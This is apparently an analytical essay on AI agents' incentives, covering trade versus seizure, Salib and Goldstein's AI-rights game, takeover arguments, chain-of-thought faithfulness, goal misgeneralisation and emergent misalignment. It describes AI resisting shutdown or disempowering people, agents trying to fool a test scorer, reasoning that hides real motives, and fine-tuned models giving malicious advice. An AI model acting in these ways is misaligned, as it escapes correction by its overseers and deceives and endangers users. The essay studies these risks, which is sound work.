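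These experiments provide little evidence about the third condition, the entry of new sellers. Hadfield and Koh note that firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and would rather not work, and neither limit necessarily applies to AI. A large firm's agents would also produce data that it could use to improve them. The economy might then shift quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries. Cheap AI labour could also help newcomers, so it isn't clear whether large firms or new ones would gain more.

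Markets also need legal institutions. States took centuries to develop the surnames, registers and identity numbers that let a seller sue a buyer, and AI agents have nothing equivalent. Hadfield and Koh suggest either registering a human for each agent or giving agents legal personality and assets, which resemble the two halves of the A-corp proposal. Some legal scholars think letting AI systems own assets could also help keep the peace between people and AI.

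### When trade pays better than seizure

Ricardo's argument about comparative advantage leaves out the option that worried Byrnes, taking the other party's property by force. Suppose a strong party trades with a weak one, and expects the trade to bring it 200 in total over the years. The weak party's land and equipment would be worth 500 to it. Whether it does better by trading then depends on what seizure would cost:

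| Cost of seizure | Net gain from seizure | Value of continued trade | Better choice for the strong party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 200 | Trade |
| 300 | 200 | 200 | Either |
| 50 | 450 | 200 | Seizure |

The gains from trade are the same in every row. They prevent seizure only while a party would lose more by seizing the property than the property is worth. A party that seizes property loses the trade, has to pay for weapons, may damage the property and risks defeat or punishment. Shopkeepers seldom have to think about this, because the police and courts make robbery risky.

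If the strong party becomes more productive, it may gain more from trade because its own time is worth more, but it can also make better use of the land. Higher productivity therefore doesn't settle which choice is better.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law pushes people and AGI towards conflict. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. If the system's aims differ from the owner's, the owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system will have reason to resist. They illustrate this with a simple game, in which "attack" includes a shutdown by people as well as an attempt by AI to disempower them:

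| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

A treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AI systems could rely on a right not to be shut down, since people could withdraw it whenever it became inconvenient. They instead propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI system might invent a vaccine in exchange for compute to use as it liked, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667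 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on how much each side values the distant future. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just require more exchanges, which is true only when the discount is very small. If the first exchange is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d. This is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.0006, or 0.06% per exchange. With a larger discount, no number of exchanges is enough. A chance that the AI will soon stop needing people has the same effect, because it could end the series early.

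Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that granting rights would show AI systems that people intended to cooperate.

Peace could also leave people with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. War is worth 40% of the resources to each side, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives each more than that. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, war would be worth about 93% to the AI, and people could keep at most about 7% in any peaceful deal.

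There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each side could still hurt the other, and neither could cheaply replace what the other produced.

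A case that Salib and Goldstein cite as a warning fits their model less well. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy Jewish merchants, whose trade had enriched the country, and kept the assets it took from them. The rest of Portugal bore much of the cost of the lost trade. The model treats "humans" and "AIs" as one player each, so it leaves out cases in which part of one side gains from an attack and the rest loses.

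### Yudkowsky's objection and Russell's gorillas

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself. Yudkowsky expects this kind of AI. He argues that comparative advantage doesn't protect a much weaker party, because a superintelligence could get more from people's land, energy and materials than from their work. This case corresponds to the row in the table above where seizure costs 50.

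Yudkowsky is right about the logic, and Salib and Goldstein don't really dispute it. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it could ignore the losses from a war, including the damage people might do to their own resources as they lost. The two sides disagree mainly about how long AI will remain strong enough to bargain but too weak to win easily, which is a question we can't answer with economics.

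Some people hope that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because space has far more resources. Yudkowsky granted in a 2024 essay that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output, but replied that billionaires don't give strangers a billionth of their wealth just because they would hardly miss it. This is a good answer if the AI doesn't care about people at all. But billionaires do give money to causes they care about, so an AI that cared even slightly about people might spare the Earth.

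Stuart Russell makes a related comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now depend on what humans decide. Russell calls the question of whether people can keep control over more intelligent machines the "gorilla problem". People can clear a forest at little risk to themselves, and the gorillas living there can't go to court and have almost nothing to trade. The comparison illustrates well what it means to have no bargaining power, but it doesn't show that AI will become powerful enough to put people in that position.

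The gorilla analogy also has an important limit. Developers train AI systems and can test them before giving them power, so people have a chance to influence the stronger party's aims, which gorillas never had. Those aims matter to the weaker party, and gorillas survive partly because some people value them. If people fail to influence an AI system's aims, having designed it won't protect them.

Salib and Goldstein offer a more hopeful comparison, to the small cleaner fish that swim safely into predators' mouths and eat the debris from their teeth. The predator is far stronger, so the peace doesn't depend on equal power. But the fish has to be worth more as a cleaner than as a meal, and the predator must have no easier way to get its teeth clean. An AI that could build robots to do people's work would have an easier option than trading with people.

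### What researchers can test now

Existing AI agents can set prices and choose between offers, so experiments can already show where competition between them fails. Experiments can't yet show whether trade would keep the peace with a much stronger AI. Salib and Goldstein put today's systems in their lowest category of power, meaning that people can reliably control them whatever aims the systems have. If an experiment let AI agents choose between trading with a partner and taking its assets, they might trade because training had taught them to behave well, or because they had no lasting use for what they could take. In either case, their choice wouldn't show how a system with aims of its own would choose if it could take the assets and keep them.

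## People: predicting an AI from what a person would do

When experiments can't show how an AI would use power, people often imagine what a person would do in its place. They do the same with the AI systems they already use. A language model writes fluent sentences and uses the word "I", so users easily assume that the rest of a human mind comes with them. This habit combines three inferences:

- People infer one skill from another. Somebody who can prove a new theorem can surely learn the rules of a simple game.
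- They infer a reaction from a situation. Most people resent an insult and work harder for a bonus.
- They infer a real reason from a stated one. If a colleague explains that she chose a supplier for its prices, the prices probably mattered.

These inferences usually work for people because people have similar brains, grow up among other people and need many of the same things. A language model has none of this background, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it could still pick up some human patterns.

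### Why language models resemble people

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains the resemblance as role play. Developers turn a language model into a chatbot by putting a kind of script before the user's message, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script with what such a character would be likely to write next.

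The role can change during a conversation, because everything the user writes becomes part of the script. Fiction is full of rejected lovers and machines that attack people to protect themselves, and a chatbot can take on either role. In early 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened them with blackmail or claimed to be in love with them.

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), develops this idea. In their account, a language model first learns to imitate a huge range of people and characters, because predicting what someone will write next requires some representation of what that person knows and wants. Later training selects and refines the Assistant, the character users mostly deal with.

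The theory explains some odd behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside a model that appear when it processes sarcastic or secretive human text. When they add such a pattern, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive too.

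Anthropic says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. That is plausible for models that learn mainly from human text, but Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the human-like character explains an assistant's behaviour. A rival view is that the underlying model has aims of its own and only acts the part. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes character training as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026, so outsiders can't easily check how companies shape the character.

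If the persona account is roughly right, an AI should behave most like a person where human text contains many examples of the behaviour and later training has not changed it. The resemblance should be weaker where developers reward something else, such as correct answers.

### Skills that come apart

In people, abilities tend to go together. Those who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and a professor of mathematics has also learned to plan a week's work. An AI's abilities depend much more on what its training covered and how well developers could score the results.

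In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a corrected set of 43 research-level mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The same month, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all the puzzles, but Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software.

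The software around the model made a large difference. Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation let it use OpenAI's features for managing the information the model keeps available as it works. The best score in March had been about 0.5%. A particular gap between an AI's skills can therefore close within months, and a list of things AI can't do will soon be out of date.

Research also requires skills that are harder to score than a mathematical answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers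 would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The AI reviewers they used to check their drafts found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

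A human engineer with time, money and a list of the paper's faults might well have started again. The agents could write code for a new experiment but were poor at judging when they needed one. This is roughly what one would expect if training mainly improves what developers can score automatically.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already predicted that AI would change the economy slowly. But a second test on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all of the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models, which may do better. An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing an AI on the job it will do, including the parts that are hard to score, instead of relying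 on its results in mathematics or programming.

### Predicting how people will react

Language models can predict many human reactions well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. In such an experiment, different groups might read different messages about a policy and then say whether they support it. The researchers asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would answer after reading each message, then compared the simulated groups' answers.

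The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which matched or beat human forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose exactly in line with the real effects, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right, because predictions that were all double the real effects would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-4 might have read about some of the results during training, but Hewitt and colleagues report that accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies.

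Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found something similar for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so two models that both write fluent English can differ greatly in this ability.

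Accuracy also depends on the kind of experiment. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments that economists ran in everyday settings, but lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Models are also poor at predicting when one factor will change the effect of another, as when a discount attracts young shoppers but not older ones. *The AI interviewer* reports that a team repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of these interactions.

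All these studies test whether a model can work out how people will react, which is different from reacting that way itself. A novelist can predict what a jealous husband will do without being jealous. The results show that the model can draw on human patterns of behaviour, but not that an AI agent will follow them when it faces a similar situation in its own work.

### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same name to predict individual choices. They made it by adjusting Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, using transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

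The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Each model's score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialist models designed for the individual experiments 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the person's actual choice. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

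Centaur also predicted people's behaviour better than specialist models when an experiment's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when players chose between three options instead of two. Binz and colleagues concluded that it could predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

Critics suspected that Centaur was using a shortcut to predict people's choices. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a forecaster can do fairly well by continuing the pattern without knowing what the task is. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat specialist models even with no description of the task. But on other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the record of past choices.

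Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the instructions for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one version, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur kept predicting the varied choices people had made under the original instructions, and still beat the specialist models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding took this as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. But anyone who read that order and then saw the participant pressing other keys would also stop expecting "J". Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them.

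A wider test by Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, counts against the simplest version of the shortcut. They trained smaller models on the same data and removed information from the transcripts step by step. The table gives the average results for eight models on 27 experiments. A score of 100% means the model predicted as well as it did with the full transcript, 0% means it did no better than random guessing, and a negative score means it did worse than random guessing.

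| What the model could read | Predictive ability that remained |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices and the layout of each round, with the details of what participants saw and were told hidden | −12% |
| Past choices only, with a list of the possible answers | −26% |

These models depended heavily on what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, and were much less reliable on new kinds of experiment. On familiar experiments, all 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best language model without the extra training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments.

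*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on an unfamiliar card-sorting task, in which players have to discover a sorting rule that later changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialist model did. When it played the game itself, it kept using old rules or abandoned correct ones more often than people did. Other critics objected that Centaur could remember more digits than people can, as O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science*'s news pages.

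*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) aptly describes Centaur's task in any experiment as finishing a story about somebody taking part in it. This can be very useful to psychologists, but a good prediction doesn't show that the model reached it by the same mental steps as the person. If the steps differ, there is less reason to trust the model's predictions in new situations.

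### Where AI assistants depart from human reactions

Most people use AI assistants, not models trained to imitate study participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Its new dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people.

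Almost every assistant was worse at predicting human responses than the model it came from. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Centaur improved on its original model in new tasks, so whether further training makes a model less human-like depends on what the training rewards.

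The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. For example, many people who are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents. The 2026 paper suggests that a model that only continues text may reproduce such mistakes because human text contains many of them, but that training for correct answers discourages them. It cites earlier findings that human-like biases in early language models tend to disappear in newer ones.

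Other human patterns also appear in AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to make worse decisions when it did. It is hard to see why Google would have rewarded that, but a character in a story might react that way. But promises of pay had no detectable effect in the experiments on AI effort, though people in stories often respond to money. So even when a reaction is common in human text, someone has to check whether a particular assistant shares it.

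Giving the model a more detailed human role doesn't solve this. Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's choices. A company that tells a chatbot to answer as a 35-year-old German nurse may get text that sounds right, but it shouldn't expect the answers of any particular nurse. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly concludes that simulated participants sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable as replacements.

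### Do models give their real reasons?

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a person thinking aloud. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on it to work out why the agents acted as they did. The reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

Researchers can test this by giving a model a misleading cue, such as suggesting a wrong answer or arranging the examples in a quiz so that the first option is always correct. Such cues can change the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains. The model then gives a plausible argument for an answer it chose partly for another reason.

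Other tests change the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written steps. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, uses a test that is easier to apply in ordinary life. If a model's reasoning gives an applicant's income as the decisive factor in refusing a loan, researchers change the income and see whether the decision changes.

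How faithfully a model reports its reasoning varies with the model and the task. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both date from early 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. But that study used only one multiple-choice test and one kind of hint, which appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

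People also give wrong accounts of their own reasons, which psychologists call confabulation. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

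A language model can produce the same kind of plausible story. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude added 36 and 59. One process inside the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, as a school textbook would. It had learned how people explain addition, but that explanation didn't match its own calculation.

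Human confabulation is therefore a good comparison, but two differences help anyone checking an AI. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model usually writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Researchers can also rerun the model from the same point with one sentence changed, which they can't do with a shopper.

Written reasoning is also more informative when the model can't do the task without it. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation or a complicated plan. METR made this argument in a 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It helps explain why the Hugging Face transcripts revealed so much, since the agents were planning over days and had to write things down. A chatbot's one-line explanation of why it preferred one job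 applicant to another deserves much less trust.

### Dennett's case for talking about beliefs and wants

Many of the descriptions above use words such as "assumed" and "wanted". The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of speaking in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He thought people could predict a chess computer's moves in three ways. They could calculate what its circuits will do, or rely on the program working as its designers intended. They could also assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. It is often the only practical one, because nobody could work through all the circuits or the program in time to make a move.

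On this view, describing a system as having beliefs and wants is justified by how well the description predicts its behaviour, and doesn't require claiming that the system is conscious. Dennett went further and held that a system people can reliably predict this way really has beliefs, but someone can use the method without accepting that. Christian List relies on similar reasoning to argue that companies are agents.

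The method works fairly well for the Hugging Face attack. An observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass the test, and that they believed the scorer would check their methods, could have predicted that they would try to fool the scorer. Inspecting the billions of numbers inside the model would not have let the observer predict this.

The main objection is that such language makes people expect an AI to resemble a person more than it does. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and keeps it in mind. A chatbot may give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the answers. Anyone who assumed it was "thinking of" something would have predicted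 the same object both times.

As Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge, a chatbot with private notes could avoid this by writing the object down, and many models now have space for such notes. But the example still shows how to test any claim about what a model believes. If the claim is useful for prediction, the model should behave the same way when somebody repeats the question or changes an irrelevant detail.

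Marks and colleagues suggest attributing beliefs and goals to the Assistant character rather than to the network that produces it, much as readers discuss what a character in a novel wants. This is a sensible compromise as long as the character stays stable. It would be misleading if the conversation moved the model into another role, or if the network had aims the character didn't share. Behaviour described as role play can also still do harm, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing a part and acting for oneself matters much less once a chatbot can send emails.

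Dennett's defence covers only the predictions that a description gets right. If we say an agent "wants" to pass a test, we may predict that it will search for ways to cheat. But the same word suggests that the agent would enjoy passing, get tired of trying or work harder for money, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

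## Evolution, children and animals: how training gives an AI its aims

If an AI agent wants something, nobody wrote that want into it. Any lasting aims it has must come from training. People explain how this could happen by comparing training with evolution, with raising a child or with breeding animals. In each of them, something favours certain behaviour for a long time, and the result is a creature with aims of its own. They differ in what they change, how often they change it and who decides what to favour:

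| | Evolution | A child's learning | Breeding | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What favours some behaviour | Survival and reproduction | The brain's own rewards, plus praise and correction | The breeder's choice of which animals mate | A score for the model's outputs |
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Genes | The model's internal numbers |
| How often | Once a generation | Almost continuously | Once a generation | After every batch of examples |
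| Who chooses what to favour | Nobody | Genes fix much of what feels good; parents choose some of the rest | The breeder | The developer |

The usual training method is gradient descent. For each batch of examples, a program calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's numbers would affect the score. It then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that improves the score.

### Soares's argument from evolution

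Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, uses evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes a creature passes on, directly or through relatives. But people use contraception, and few care about their genes as such. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the usual inference. Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and humans didn't end up aiming at what it selected for, so we shouldn't expect an AI to aim at its training target by default.

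In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares uses a thought experiment to check whether people aim at genetic fitness. Suppose someone offered to kill you and use your atoms to build something that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who aimed at genetic fitness would welcome the offer, but most people would find it abhorrent.

Soares separates this mild claim, that people trade fitness off against other things, from a stronger one. He thinks it would not be good enough for an AI to value something close to goodness, in the way that people's love for their children seems close to valuing fitness. Parents would go on loving children who somehow no longer had genes, so love and fitness can diverge, and they diverge further as people gain power to change their surroundings. He expects the same of an AI that starts to pursue its aims outside the conditions of its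 training.

One reader replied that if people settle the galaxy, they will have spread their genes far more successfully than any other animal. That would be a result of their intelligence and wouldn't show that they had aimed at it. But people who worry about AI mostly care about results, so the reply somewhat weakens the stronger claim.

### Pope's reply

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this comparison misdescribes what happened to people. The worry about AI is that a system trained in one setting will behave differently in another. But nobody trained human beings on the ancient savanna and then released them into a modern city. People born today learn from modern surroundings, while their ancestors learned from ancient ones, and Pope calls these different training runs. If a developer trained one copy of a program on chess and a fresh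 copy on poker, there would be no reason to worry that the second copy didn't try to win at chess.

Pope considers learning within a lifetime a much closer match for AI training than evolution. If a brain makes only two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while evolution adjusts the genes once in that time. Evolution sets up the learner and its rewards, and most of what develops after that comes from the learner's experience.

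He uses the same numbers to argue against Soares's "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap and its good behaviour fails to carry over. Pope argues that human abilities leapt because culture let people pass on what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning were passed on, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. AI developers don't throw away almost all of a model's learning between updates, so they have no such bottleneck to remove. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly by contributing to AI research, but that would be a different mechanism.

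*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* questions whether the point about separate training runs is reassuring. If that point is right, a creature's aims depend heavily on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those details. The response also makes the good point that if people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, everyone would have taken it as a hopeful sign for AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least slight evidence against optimism.

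How much the human case counts as evidence about training depends on how unusual evolution is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training usually leaves a mind with unintended aims and that it rarely does. If it usually does, the chance that people would turn out as they have might be 95%. If it rarely does, Soares might put that chance at 20%, and the human case would then raise the probability that training usually produces unintended aims from 50% to 83%. Pope might put the chance at 80% or more, because evolution works so differently from training. At 80%, the probability would rise only to 54%.

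These figures are made up, and nobody can replace them with measured ones, because there is only one human species to learn from. The human case proves that a capable mind can have aims other than the one selection favoured, but we can't use it to estimate how likely this is for an AI.

Soares and Yudkowsky don't think training closely resembles evolution. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, and that evolution could add only a few bits of information per generation. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and with so little room, the simplest way for evolution to make them look friendly was to make them actually friendly. Gradient descent can adjust billions of numbers for every batch of training data, so a model has room to learn how a friend talks without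 becoming friendly itself.

This is a plausible reason not to expect kindness to appear in AI just because it appeared in people. But the extra room also lets a model learn what people mean by kindness, whereas human genes contain no concept of genetic fitness. Only experiments can show whether that concept guides what the model does.

### Why a good upbringing works on children

If learning within a lifetime is the better match, developers might hope to bring up an AI well, as parents do a child. Most children whose parents treat them kindly and set clear limits grow into decent adults, but those parents build on wants their children are born with. A baby wants comfort and company before anyone has taught it anything, and praise works because approval already feels good.

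*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a forum essay, points out that a child's inborn rewards also make a parent's job harder. Bullying, cheating and lying can all feel good to a child, and parents can't switch those rewards off. A developer decides what to reward, so it doesn't have to fight an inborn taste for cruelty in the model, but it can't rely on inborn affection either. When a parent explains that a remark hurt somebody, the explanation usually works because the child already cares a little. A model may understand the explanation perfectly without caring at all.

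Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, suggests that developers give AI "maternal instincts". As Zhao (2025) reports, he thinks an AI with these instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, because most mothers wouldn't switch off their concern for their children to make life easier. This may be right about an AI that already cares, but it doesn't explain how to make an AI care. Evolution gave mothers the instinct before they had children, but developers would have to produce it by training, so they would still face the original problem of how to train an AI to have the aims they want.

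### Chimpanzees, tiger cubs and dogs

Cotra's baby chimpanzee is raised like a child, but without a child's genes, the upbringing isn't enough. Hinton made the same point with a tiger cub, in an interview covered by Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He said people should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, which he called a wild guess.

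Unlike a cub or a young chimpanzee, a finished model doesn't mature. Its internal numbers stay the same until somebody trains it again. But its situation can change when people give it new tools, more time or access to money. The comparison is useful here because, for animals and models alike, good behaviour in a weak position is poor evidence of good behaviour in a strong one. The idea that an AI has a hidden nature waiting to emerge needs separate evidence.

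Barnett asks why Cotra didn't choose a golden retriever. Part of the answer is that people bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans, and nobody did this with chimpanzees. According to the essay on selective breeding, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and they have a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most of the breeds that attack people unprompted were bred for aggression.

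The essay argues that a developer resembles a breeder, because both choose what to select for and the environment in which they select. The developer has finer control, because gradient descent corrects the model on every batch, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation.

The breeding analogy offers limited comfort, because breeders get what they select for, which may not be what they wanted. The essay gives the example of a model that developers reward for pleasing its users, and that may therefore confirm the delusions of a user in distress. Affection that works well in a household pet may also not survive a great increase in power. In another of the essay's hypothetical examples, superintelligent dogs build a paradise full of ideal owners and have no further use for real people.

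Even so, the breeding analogy makes clear that somebody is responsible, while the evolution analogy obscures this. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems because people who build something have a kind of responsibility for it that nobody has for the course of evolution.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments on simple game-playing programs first showed clearly how training can produce the wrong aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

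The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in training, so the points did not favour either goal. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

CoinRun is better evidence for Soares's mild claim than evolution is. In CoinRun, a single system trained in one setting and then acted in another, and Pope says human history is not an example of this. The reward was also correct, so a badly chosen score can't explain the failure.

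But the mistake was easy to correct. The agent made it less often as researchers placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, scattering the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned the right goal by continuing to learn in the changed levels, without any information about rewards there.

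These results favour the comparison with breeding, because whoever controls the training environment can usually remove the mistake by varying it. But they have to know what to vary. That is easy to see when the coin is always on the right, but nobody can list everything that happened to occur together in the text and tasks used to train a language model.

### How bad car advice produced a villain

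In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The examples in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) include praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Betley's team named this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its makers or users didn't intend.

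Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong advice in any of the eight fields caused misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

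Rewarding a model for wrong answers, without showing it any, also worked. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training was drawing on something the model had already learned. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o they called a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed such answers.

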